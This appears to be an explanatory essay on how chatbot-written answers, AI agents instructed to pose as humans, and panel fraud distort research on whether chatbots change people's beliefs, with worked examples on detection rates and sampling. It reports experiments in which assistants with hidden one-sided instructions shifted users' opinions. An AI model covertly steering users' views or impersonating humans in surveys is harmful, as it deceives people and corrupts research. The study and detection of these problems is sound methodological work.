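# Measuring how AI changes people's beliefs when the evidence may be machine-written

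## How machine-written text enters the evidence

A language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes text in reply to text, and a chatbot is a language model that people converse with. Researchers who study whether chatbots change users' beliefs about politics, medicine or the chatbots themselves depend mostly on what users report in surveys, online forums and personal testimonials. Language models can now write all of these, so a researcher may mistake a machine's output for a person's opinion. This is especially a problem when the researcher is studying the machine's influence on that person.

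In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 825 US adults about subjective experience in AI systems, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from a viewpoint of one's own. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the median probability they gave for AI systems already having subjective experience was 5%. Suppose a similar survey asks whether chatbots are conscious and has a text box for the respondent's opinion. One respondent, a heavy user who half believes that her chatbot has feelings, copies the question into the chatbot and pastes its reply into the box.

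If a survey respondent has a chatbot answer a question about whether it is conscious, the chatbot will probably say it is not. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models from three publicly downloadable families more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied having it themselves. Commercial chatbots may answer differently. Whatever the chatbot answers, the researcher can identify the source only by the account that sent the text, so he records the answer as the respondent's belief. If the answer is a denial, he counts her as a sceptic without learning what she actually believes.

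Contamination is the presence of machine-written answers or posts in data meant to record people's own answers. It does more harm when its share differs between the groups a researcher is comparing, which is called differential contamination. Suppose that 40% of heavy chatbot users and 20% of light users think chatbots may be conscious, but 30% of heavy users and 5% of light users paste in a chatbot's denial, whatever they believe. The survey will then record 28% and 19%, shrinking a true gap of 20 points to 9.

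### Surveys, forum posts and testimonials

Survey answers are the easiest of this evidence to collect in bulk. Some are closed (the respondent picks a number or an option) and some are open (the respondent writes). The risk of fraud depends most on where the respondents come from. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, picks addresses at random from a list of US homes and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Panel companies find them through online advertising, self-enrolment and email lists (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Opt-in samples are cheaper because random recruitment takes time and labour.

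Paid surveys attract fraud because one person can collect the payment many times. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's work on methods, calculates that someone running five automated accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece, could in principle make $30,000 a month. Pew's own panel members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive $11 on average per survey, so a cheat among them would earn about $22 a month.

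Researchers collect forum posts by searching or downloading public discussions, then pick out the posts that bear on their question and sort them by what the writers appear to believe. These posts appeal to researchers largely because nobody asked for them, but researchers usually know nothing about the writers beyond a username. Testimonials are first-person accounts of an experience, such as a user's story of how months of conversation with a chatbot convinced him that it was alive. Researchers and journalists gather them through interviews, web forms and appeals for stories. These collections are usually small, so a single invented account can distort them.

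### Panel fraud before language models

People cheated survey panels long before they had chatbots to help them, and many answered without paying attention. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They classed 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources as bogus, compared with 1% in two panels recruited by home address. Respondents were classed as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Some had used a search engine the way a respondent would now use a chatbot. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, a number of people pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington, which were the top search results.

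Bogus respondents tend to answer yes. In that study, 78% of them approved of President Trump and 84% approved of Obamacare, and in Mercer's November 2024 survey, one respondent in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. This tendency distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov that appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew repeated the question with a probability-based sample and got 3%, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. Surveys could overstate belief in conscious chatbots in the same way. Respondents who paste in a chatbot's denial that it is conscious would lower the estimate instead, but researchers cannot assume the two errors will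 cancel out.

Some respondents used other people's accounts. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes how the psychologist Leib Litman and his colleagues traced bad data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identification numbers. They also showed pictures of objects to supposedly American respondents with a record of poor answers, and 96% used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. Other researchers had assumed such respondents were bots, which are scripted programs that fill in forms, but Litman's team invited them to video interviews and spoke with real people.

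Scripted bots existed, but they were hard to tell from careless humans. Pozzar and colleagues (2020), in *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality*, used social media to advertise a health survey for women with ovarian cancer, and hundreds of ineligible or automated respondents got past their checks. The survey drew 576 responses in seven hours. Of the 271 respondents who claimed to be eligible, the team judged 94.5% fraudulent and the rest suspicious. *Flagged for Fraud* (2025) repeats these figures.

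In one case the panel companies committed the fraud. *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2026) reports that, starting in 2014, staff at Op4G and later at a second firm, Slice, paid recruits they called "ants" to pose as survey takers. Staff coached the ants on screening questions, how long to stay in a survey and how to hide their location, and the firms billed clients over $10 million for the tainted work. Staff mixed real answers with fake ones, so clients could not separate them afterwards. One client, the psychologist David Victorson, threw out his data on mindfulness and collected it again. *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that his main findings held, with slightly different numbers. Other researchers retracted a paper because they could no longer vouch for it.

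### Mediation, delegation and spillover

Language models gave a better tool to all these people, and to honest respondents too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three routes by which the models affect data from online studies: partial mediation, full delegation and spillover. The paper is about experiments and surveys, but it adds that machine text can get into social media posts as well.

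In partial mediation, a person submits an AI-assisted answer, one that a language model has partly drafted, translated or polished. The pasted denial about consciousness is an extreme example. A milder one would be a respondent who thinks in Spanish, writes three blunt sentences about why he trusts his chatbot, and has the chatbot turn them into smooth English. Models write with less variety than people do and fall back on the patterns that dominate their training data, which over-represent educated people in rich Western countries. So even when respondents have no bad intent, their answers bunch around the middle and the real differences between them shrink. This removes the most useful evidence for a study of belief change, which is odd or extreme views in respondents' own words. Writing with a model's help may also change what a respondent thinks, so that he sincerely believes the answer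 by the time he submits it.

In full delegation, an AI agent, which is a language model connected to a browser or other tools, completes the whole survey in the person's place, from the consent form to the last question. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine such set-ups on a survey about people's associations with artificial intelligence and their trust in it, running each set-up 40 times. They gave every agent an age and a sex and told it to identify as human. Three set-ups ran entirely on the researchers' own machine and cost only electricity, while the other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 in fees per completed survey. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey, so all but the most expensive set-up could have made money, leaving aside hardware and the effort of getting an account onto a platform.

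An agent's answers do not express anyone's beliefs. The agents' free text differed markedly from what people wrote, but their ratings, including those of trust in AI, did not clearly distinguish them from people, so a researcher who asks only for ratings would have little in the answers to go on when looking for agents. Delegation is particularly damaging to experiments, since a model's training may lead it to respond differently to the treatment and control conditions, and the researcher would then report the difference as an effect on people. Since one person can also send agents into many studies at once, a hundred seemingly independent respondents may be one program using different personas.

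Spillover can occur without any machine-written text, when real people answer differently because they expect AI to be involved or have already been exposed to it. Rilla and colleagues give the example of a player in a strategic game who suspects that the other player is a language model, or is using one, and so cooperates less or reveals less. In a study of persuasion, a participant might discount everything a human partner tells her because she has decided that the partner is a chatbot, and the researcher would then be measuring the effect of that belief. Earlier exposure to AI can also change how people express themselves. There is evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared, and some respondents may avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot. People can also come to think that using a model in a survey is acceptable, which makes mediation more likely.

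Spillover distorts the data, although it is not contamination by the definition above, because a person produced the answer. Software that looks for machine-written text cannot find it. Precautions can make spillover worse, since a prominent warning against AI use reminds honest participants that others may be using it.

Rilla and colleagues also ran a pilot study on Prolific. They logged attempts to copy or paste on a page with one open question, and 45% of participants did one or both. Many of the answers looked machine-written, and some contained phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But copying and pasting are not proof of LLM use, because people also copy a question to look up a word or put it through an ordinary translation program, and they paste in answers that they drafted themselves in another window. The introduction to the preprint, Rilla, Werner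 and colleagues (2025), *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, therefore claimed too much when it described evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions. The published version says only that the actions suggest potential cases.

The 45% figure is an upper bound only on AI use that involved copying and pasting in that pilot. It does not cover participants who read a chatbot's answer off their phone and type it in. It also misses most agents, since seven of the nine set-ups never tried to paste, while the other two did so on every run. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added other checks, and 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. The rest may have given up on AI, or they may have started retyping its answers. A few participants who passed every check did submit identical nonsensical answers,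 which is consistent with retyping.

### How often a check is right

Any method of detecting machine answers will miss some of them and wrongly flag some human ones. The method's true positive rate is the share of machine respondents or texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human respondents or texts that it flags. Suppose a survey gets 1,000 answers, 100 from machines and 900 from people, and a detector (software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written) flags 80 of the machine answers and 18 of the human ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%. Of the 98 flagged answers, 18 come from people. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers came from machines, a detector with the same rates would flag 8 machine answers and about 20 human ones, so most of the flagged answers would come from people.

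Real checks can have true positive rates far below 80%. Kennedy and colleagues told respondents to choose "Silver" from a list to prove that they were reading, and 84% of the bogus respondents passed, so the check caught 16% of bogus respondents of all kinds taken together. As for false positives, the Association for Psychological Science cites a 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which verified humans failed tests for AI about 2% of the time.

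Both rates depend on the score above which the researcher flags a text, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.5 flags two of the machine texts and one of the human texts. With a threshold of 0.65, the researcher flags the same two machine texts and no human ones. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a researcher who plans to exclude flagged answers also needs to know the two rates at the chosen threshold.

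## Deciding whether to measure beliefs, statements or texts

Even a perfect detector could establish only that a machine wrote an answer. Whether that invalidates the answer depends on what the researcher wanted to learn: what a person privately believes, what he is willing to state as his own view, or what text circulates under his name. When people wrote everything themselves, researchers could often treat these three as the same, because someone who wrote a long defence of an opinion had at least thought about it and usually held it. Now someone can use a chatbot to write and publish a long defence of an opinion he hasn't thought about and doesn't hold.

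### What a single post is evidence of

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for an essay on whether it is conscious. The chatbot writes eight paragraphs concluding that it may well be, and he posts them on a forum under his own username without adding a word.

The post is strong evidence of what people read about machine consciousness, because the essay is public and can persuade readers whoever wrote it. It is much weaker evidence of what the man is willing to state. He presumably doesn't mind being associated with the essay, but he may have meant it as a joke or as an example of what chatbots write, or he may have posted it on behalf of the chatbot's persona, as some users do. The post is almost no evidence of what he privately believes, since he could have posted it whether he was convinced, undecided or sceptical. The essay's conclusion also depends on how he worded the request and which model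 he used.

If he had added "I agree with all of this", the post would be good evidence of a statement and fair evidence of a belief. But approval of a machine's text is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each. The writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone, and in about half of those cases one reason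 they gave was that it reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they judged writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the writers' own, even though the analysis excluded AI-assisted paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. The increase in apparent confidence was largest for writers who had seemed unsure, so the assisted paragraphs also made people look more alike. The distortion was largest when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, and about half as large when it rewrote or improved a full paragraph. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions did not reliably make people edit more or prefer the AI version less.

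These figures compare two texts from the same person, and neither text directly measures what that person believes. Someone who writes timidly may hold a view firmly, in which case the assisted paragraph could reflect it better. But most of the writers disliked the idea of AI making their political stances look more extreme, so it is hard to argue that they had meant to sound that way. A researcher who graded the paragraphs for strength of opinion would get different results from the two sets, even though both came from the same people with the same opinions.

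Machine help can also make people look less opinionated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and a random 55 of them had access to a model. About half of the 55 used it to generate much of their text. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm view may have used it more, so the model may not have caused all of the extra neutrality. The British writers' results may have differed because those writers had settled on a position before the model wrote anything, while the Americans could give it the question without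 first taking a position.

Proofreading poses the same risk to a lesser degree. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, and asked for various kinds of revision. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A survey respondent who asked a chatbot to tidy up his answer could submit a claim he never made.

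### When the machine's text is the effect

Machine-written text can hide what a respondent believes, but in a study of influence it may also be evidence of that influence. People who let a chatbot write their love letters, complaints and opinions have changed their behavior, whether or not their beliefs have changed. A researcher who deletes every machine-written answer as an error may remove the people whom chatbots have influenced most.

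Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, partly to find users who handed over decisions or actions that depended on their own values. Some users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted messages the chatbot had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They noticed only afterwards that the text under their name differed from what they would have stated.

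They also give a hypothetical case in which an AI's error could go unnoticed. Someone who values a forest but is short of time has an AI draft his public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates his position. His beliefs haven't changed, but the officials who tally the comments will count him on the wrong side. A researcher studying public consultations would want to record the comment as it stands, while one studying the man's attitude to forests should exclude it.

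Such cases are rare in the data. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential because they could seldom see what users did next. People who do send machine-written text may not disclose it. In two studies reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), with 30 and 96 participants, people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they also did not publicly disclose that an AI had written it. The lack of a disclaimer is therefore poor evidence that a person endorses the text.

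### Whether writing with AI changes the writer's mind

A person can also come to believe a text after helping to write it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,506 Americans from Prolific, who wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else saw suggested continuations from OpenAI's GPT-3 when they paused for about a second and a half, and could accept them word by word, ask for new ones or carry on writing. Hidden instructions made the model argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad, and the people who saw suggestions were randomly split in half between the two versions.

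Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. The assistant shifted the posts towards its own side by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). In a survey after the writing task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The posts shifted more than twice as far as the attitudes, so a researcher who read only the posts would have overestimated how much people had changed their minds. The comparison is rough because the attitude figure comes from a single survey question.

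Haste explains some of the shift in the posts. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most, and one participant in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the model. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes also shifted (d = 0.34). Participants also seem unlikely to have been trying to please the experimenters, since only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Even among people whose views the model contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

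The experiment shows what a strongly one-sided assistant can do on a topic where few people have entrenched views. Jakesch and colleagues chose both deliberately, and ordinary chatbots are usually less one-sided. The researchers measured attitudes in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted. After the task, participants also reported what they had thought before it, and the assistant had shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. People who describe how a chatbot changed their minds may therefore also misremember what they believed before.

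Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues applied the method to more contested questions in 2026, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, and those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The views of people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, and that warnings before or after writing did not prevent the shift.

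If the suggestions worked only by supplying good arguments, ready-made arguments should have worked about as well. Jakesch and colleagues had already doubted that explanation, because their participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of gradually moving towards it. Another possible explanation is self-perception, in which people without a firm view may infer what they think from what they write. That fits the people who accepted a lot of the suggested text, but not those who accepted none and still changed their views.

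In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an account that covers both. They interviewed 19 people straight after a similar task, replaying each person's writing session on screen, and reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. When a suggestion appeared, writers tended to stop working out their own view and consider whether they agreed with the suggestion instead. One participant had planned to focus on the good side of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and argued against them, and so still wrote about the assistant's topics. In the 2023 sessions, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connection. Because the assistants were assigned at random, this difference is good evidence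 that the suggestions influenced what people considered.

The writers felt in full control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. Asking people whether an AI has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out. The order of questions also matters. If a survey asks for a written answer before a rating, and respondents draft the answer with an AI assistant, the assistant may already have influenced their rating. Putting the rating first avoids this, but people who have committed to a rating may resist changing it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for one before the task.

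### Who answers through a chatbot

How often respondents do this is harder to establish than what happens when they do. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of the people they surveyed on Prolific said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, adds that the researchers surveyed about 800 people and promised that an admission would not affect their eligibility for later studies. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than 10% very frequently. The 34% is therefore the share of people who had ever done it, and the share of answers written with AI must have been lower. The figure also dates from 2024 and depends on people admitting they used AI.

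The most common reason respondents gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many used it when they found the instructions unclear. Those who never used it tended to say that it would be cheating or would damage the research. Xu distinguishes respondents who use a model to express their own opinions from those who borrow its description of what other people think. The first group has made statements, though perhaps distorted ones, while the second has only submitted texts. A researcher who reads such a text as the respondent's belief is in the same position as one who reads the forum essay that way.

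Zhang and colleagues also compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers they generated using language models. The generated answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly in describing social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A sample full of generated answers would make the public look kinder and more united in its views than it is. Answers that a person wrote and a model polished probably differ less from purely human ones, as the British experiment suggests.

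### Why unequal AI use is worse than noise

Respondents who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI, so a comparison of Republicans with Democrats could partly compare people who used a model with people who did not. Studies of chatbot influence are especially vulnerable to this problem, called differential contamination, because their groups differ in how much they use chatbots. The heaviest users are presumably the most likely to have a chatbot open when a survey asks for their opinion. This link is inferred rather than measured, but it is very likely.

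Random noise is a much milder problem. If people's ratings vary randomly by a few points, the errors roughly cancel out, and a larger sample gives a steadier average. If the same share of each group pasted in the same chatbot answer, the gap between the groups would shrink but keep its direction. If the shares differ, the gap can shrink, grow, reverse or appear where there was none. A larger sample doesn't correct this, because it only narrows the margin of error around a wrong figure.

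Heavy users will look more sceptical about chatbot consciousness than light users if more of them paste chatbot-written denials into their answers, even if both groups believe the same things. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that long experience of chatbots teaches people not to credit them with feelings.

Random assignment does not remove the problem. If a researcher randomly assigns half the participants to use a chatbot every day for a month, the two groups are alike at the start. By the end, the chatbot group has a new habit and may use the chatbot to answer the final questionnaire. Comparisons over time have the same problem because AI use has grown between surveys. Answers to open-ended questions may become more alike from year to year because the public is reaching agreement, or only because more respondents are consulting the same few models.

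### When the person and the chatbot answer together

Some of this may not be error. Rilla and colleagues ask at what point AI-assisted behaviour stops being pollution and becomes part of the normal conditions researchers must account for. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 paper in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, raises the same possibility, on the condition that a study specifies its "target cognitive system", meaning whose thinking it sets out to describe. That could be the person alone or the person together with an AI.

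A study of public comments or online debate can reasonably measure a person and their chatbot together. People have long consulted friends, newspapers and, more recently, search engines before giving an opinion, and researchers don't usually regard a respondent who has read the paper that morning as contaminated. If someone uses a chatbot to write to their representative, comment on planning proposals and argue online, and intends to keep doing so, their unaided opinion may be a poor guide to what they will contribute to public life.

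The choice is much harder to defend in a study of whether chatbots change beliefs, because the chatbot is the suspected cause. If it also helps write the answers, heavy users will sound like chatbots even if their beliefs haven't changed, and researchers will find an influence that their own measurements introduced. The pair of person and chatbot is also unstable. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, which may shift the stated opinions of everyone who answers through it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

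A researcher who wants to measure people together with their chatbots therefore needs to record which model each person used and what it did. A paragraph that a model wrote from a person's single rating and a paragraph that it only reworded are both AI-assisted, but the person contributed far more to the second. Careful, coherent prose no longer shows that a person did the thinking in text-heavy online tasks, where *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places the greatest risk. A study of the person alone has to get its strongest evidence from settings where someone supervises the respondents or has checked who they are, because the paper rates those settings as less at risk.

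## Choosing where respondents come from

Sitting with people while they answer is the surest way to know who is answering, but it is also the most expensive. Most studies of chatbot users use cheaper methods. The choice of source matters more than any later safeguard, because checks inside a questionnaire can only screen the people who reach it. Researchers have four options, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive per answer: recruit respondents from a marketplace, recruit them from a panel that vets its members, use a panel drawn at random from home addresses, or supervise each respondent.

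### What each source proves

A marketplace sends a survey to many panel companies at once and sells the answers. The buyer learns that the survey was completed on some device, but little about who was using it. Mercer bought his November 2024 sample of 11,114 people from one marketplace, Cint's Lucid Marketplace, and tested whether a researcher can verify respondents' identities afterwards. He asked respondents for their names and home addresses and looked them up in a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered American voters. About half agreed, and 73% of those matched a record, which left 36% of the sample.

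The matched respondents gave worse data than the full sample. Twelve percent of them said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of which asked about uncommon things, compared with 7% of the full sample and 3% of people who had refused to give their details. Many honest people don't want to give a stranger their address, while some bogus respondents supplied details accurate enough to match, possibly somebody else's. Matching also excludes people who aren't registered to vote.

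A direct panel, such as Prolific or Connect, recruits and keeps its own members, so each account builds up a history. Connect is run by CloudResearch, which also sells fraud screening, and it requires a government identity document and a matching selfie before anyone can take a survey. The polling company Verasight says in *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* that it follows its members' answers over weeks and months and removes inconsistent ones. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, writes that well-run platforms allow one account per person and limit how many surveys each person gets. Gordon argues that this leaves little profit in fraud, since a cheat who is caught loses the account and its earnings.

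CloudResearch says an AI agent cannot pass its identity check without a stolen identity or a compromised account, and that these would be hard to obtain in bulk. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, were less confident about such checks in general, because AI tools could already fake a selfie of a person holding a driving licence and fraudsters could buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

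Even a perfect identity check at sign-up shows only that a real person opened the account, not that the same person later answered a given survey or wrote the answers herself. She may have sold or lent the account, connected it to an AI agent, or pasted the questions into a chatbot. Bradley (2026), the chief executive of Prolific, describes the company's identity verification as "bank-grade" in *The AI agent debate in online research*. Rilla and colleagues ran their pilot on Prolific, and 45% of participants tried to copy or paste.

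Respondents from vetted panels seem less likely to use AI than those from the worst alternatives. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that under 10% of respondents on Prolific gave AI-assisted answers, compared with over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though the surveys had only 250 respondents in all.

Vetting cannot make volunteers resemble the public. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a 2024 survey about the moral standing of AI, given to a nationally representative sample and a Prolific sample. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw lower risks from it, according to the summary of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum. A researcher who used Prolific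 to estimate how many Americans worry about the treatment of chatbots could therefore get too low a figure, even if every respondent were real and honest.

Removing bogus respondents can expose a bias that they had masked. Before screening, Mercer's sample split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, close to the result of the 2024 election. Removing suspected bogus respondents put Harris ahead by 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. Genuine volunteers had leaned towards Harris, and bogus respondents had offset this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump, the winner.

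Probability panels address both problems at recruitment, because nobody can volunteer or open a second account. This protects a study from one person posing as hundreds, but it does much less to stop members from asking a chatbot to improve their wording. Courtney Kennedy concedes in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that members could use AI to answer.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, worked with the polling company Ipsos to survey 2,015 US adults about AI in October 2026, using such a panel recruited by address. A sample of this size is too small for comparing people who share an unusual belief. If one adult in a hundred is convinced that a chatbot loves them, the sample contains only about 20 such people. A researcher might use the probability panel to estimate how common the belief is, and recruit believers elsewhere to study how they came to it.

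In a supervised session, the researcher can see who is typing and whether a phone is out. Video calls cost less than meeting in person and can still reveal a lot. *The Bot Olympics* reports that CloudResearch paid suspicious respondents to complete a survey on a live call and saw rooms of 10 to 20 computers where workers who did not speak English helped each other get past screening questions. But Adler and colleagues warn that AI can give a caller someone else's face, so a video call is weaker evidence of identity than a visit.

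In-person samples are usually smaller and less diverse than online ones. People may also be reluctant to tell a stranger face to face that their chatbot has feelings. One compromise is to survey people online, invite a random few hundred of them to supervised sessions, and compare the two sets of answers. The researcher should report how many declined, since people with something to hide are the least likely to attend.

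### How bogus answers inflate rare beliefs

Whether the cheaper sources are good enough depends on the question. Opt-in and probability polls can give similar results for a common opinion among all adults, such as approval of the president, but can differ greatly for a rare belief in a group that fraudsters often impersonate.

In the best-known case, 20% of young Americans in an opt-in poll called the Holocaust a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes how Pew put five of the poll's questions, with the same wording and format, to 5,140 members of its own panel in January 2024. In Pew's poll, 3% of young adults called the Holocaust a myth, and they were no more likely to do so than any other age group. On abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll said that it should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared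 with 23% in Pew's.

Pew did not re-interview the original respondents, so it could only infer that bogus answers had caused the difference. Its earlier work strongly supports that inference. In February 2022 it asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those who said they were under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes. Almost no Americans have such a licence. Many of these respondents were probably neither young nor Hispanic, and may have claimed to be to qualify for surveys.

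Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose that 3% of genuine respondents hold a belief, that 22% of the sample is bogus, and that bogus respondents agree with the statement 80% of the time. The survey will find that 20% hold the belief, over six times the true share. If half of genuine respondents held the belief instead, the survey would find 57%.

Strong beliefs about chatbots are often rare, and researchers are especially interested in young people because many of them use chatbots. Respondents who say yes to everything also cause a problem here that they did not cause for the Holocaust question. They will claim both that they use a chatbot every day and that they think it is conscious, which creates a false link between the two. Suppose a survey has 900 genuine respondents, 200 of them daily users, and 5% of both daily users and everyone else believe chatbots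 are conscious. Suppose it also has 100 bogus respondents who all claim daily use, 80 of whom also claim the belief. The survey will then show the belief among 30% of daily users and 5% of the rest, even though chatbots have had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

In *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, Meneses describes a more recent case, the withdrawal of a widely publicised 2024 survey that had claimed church attendance was rising in Britain, and links it to bogus respondents and AI-assisted fraud. The Holocaust poll shows that ordinary yes-saying is enough to cause such an error. AI agents would not necessarily make the same error, because they can answer absurd questions sensibly, so a researcher also needs to know how common agents are.

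### Two counts of AI agents

Two preprints from 2026 tried to measure how many responses on real survey platforms come from AI agents, and their main figures differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 separate samples from ten platforms. Its main test was an automated check of the software through which answers arrive, and it also used six behavioural signs. The study flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents, and at most 1% on every other platform.

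Even the Mechanical Turk cases were probably not modern AI agents. Gordon, the lead author, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that the flagged responses were poor in consistency, comprehension and honesty. When his team ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots beat human respondents on nearly every measure. The flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots. If good agents give better answers than people, picking a platform for its high-quality answers gives a researcher no protection against them. The low count therefore depends heavily on the environment check.

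The study found that the quality of human respondents was a bigger problem than AI use. Direct panels gave better data than hybrid platforms, which gave better data than marketplaces, and these differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using chatbots to help with their answers. Bradley, who heads a direct panel, estimates that one good respondent, at a 90% quality threshold, costs $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. By that measure, direct panels are cheaper than marketplaces, the reverse of the usual order, though the estimate depends on how the study defined quality.

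*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a more worrying result. The researchers chose tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents running on various prompts, then gave the tests to respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The researchers also showed that undetected agents can change a survey's results, but concluded that some platforms seem to provide data with few agents in it.

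The choice of platforms may explain part of the gap. One study covered ten platforms and the other seven, and both found large differences between platforms. Selection within a platform matters too. Gordon said his study used participants with high approval ratings, meaning people whose earlier answers had satisfied the company. A researcher who accepts anyone may get a different mix of respondents.

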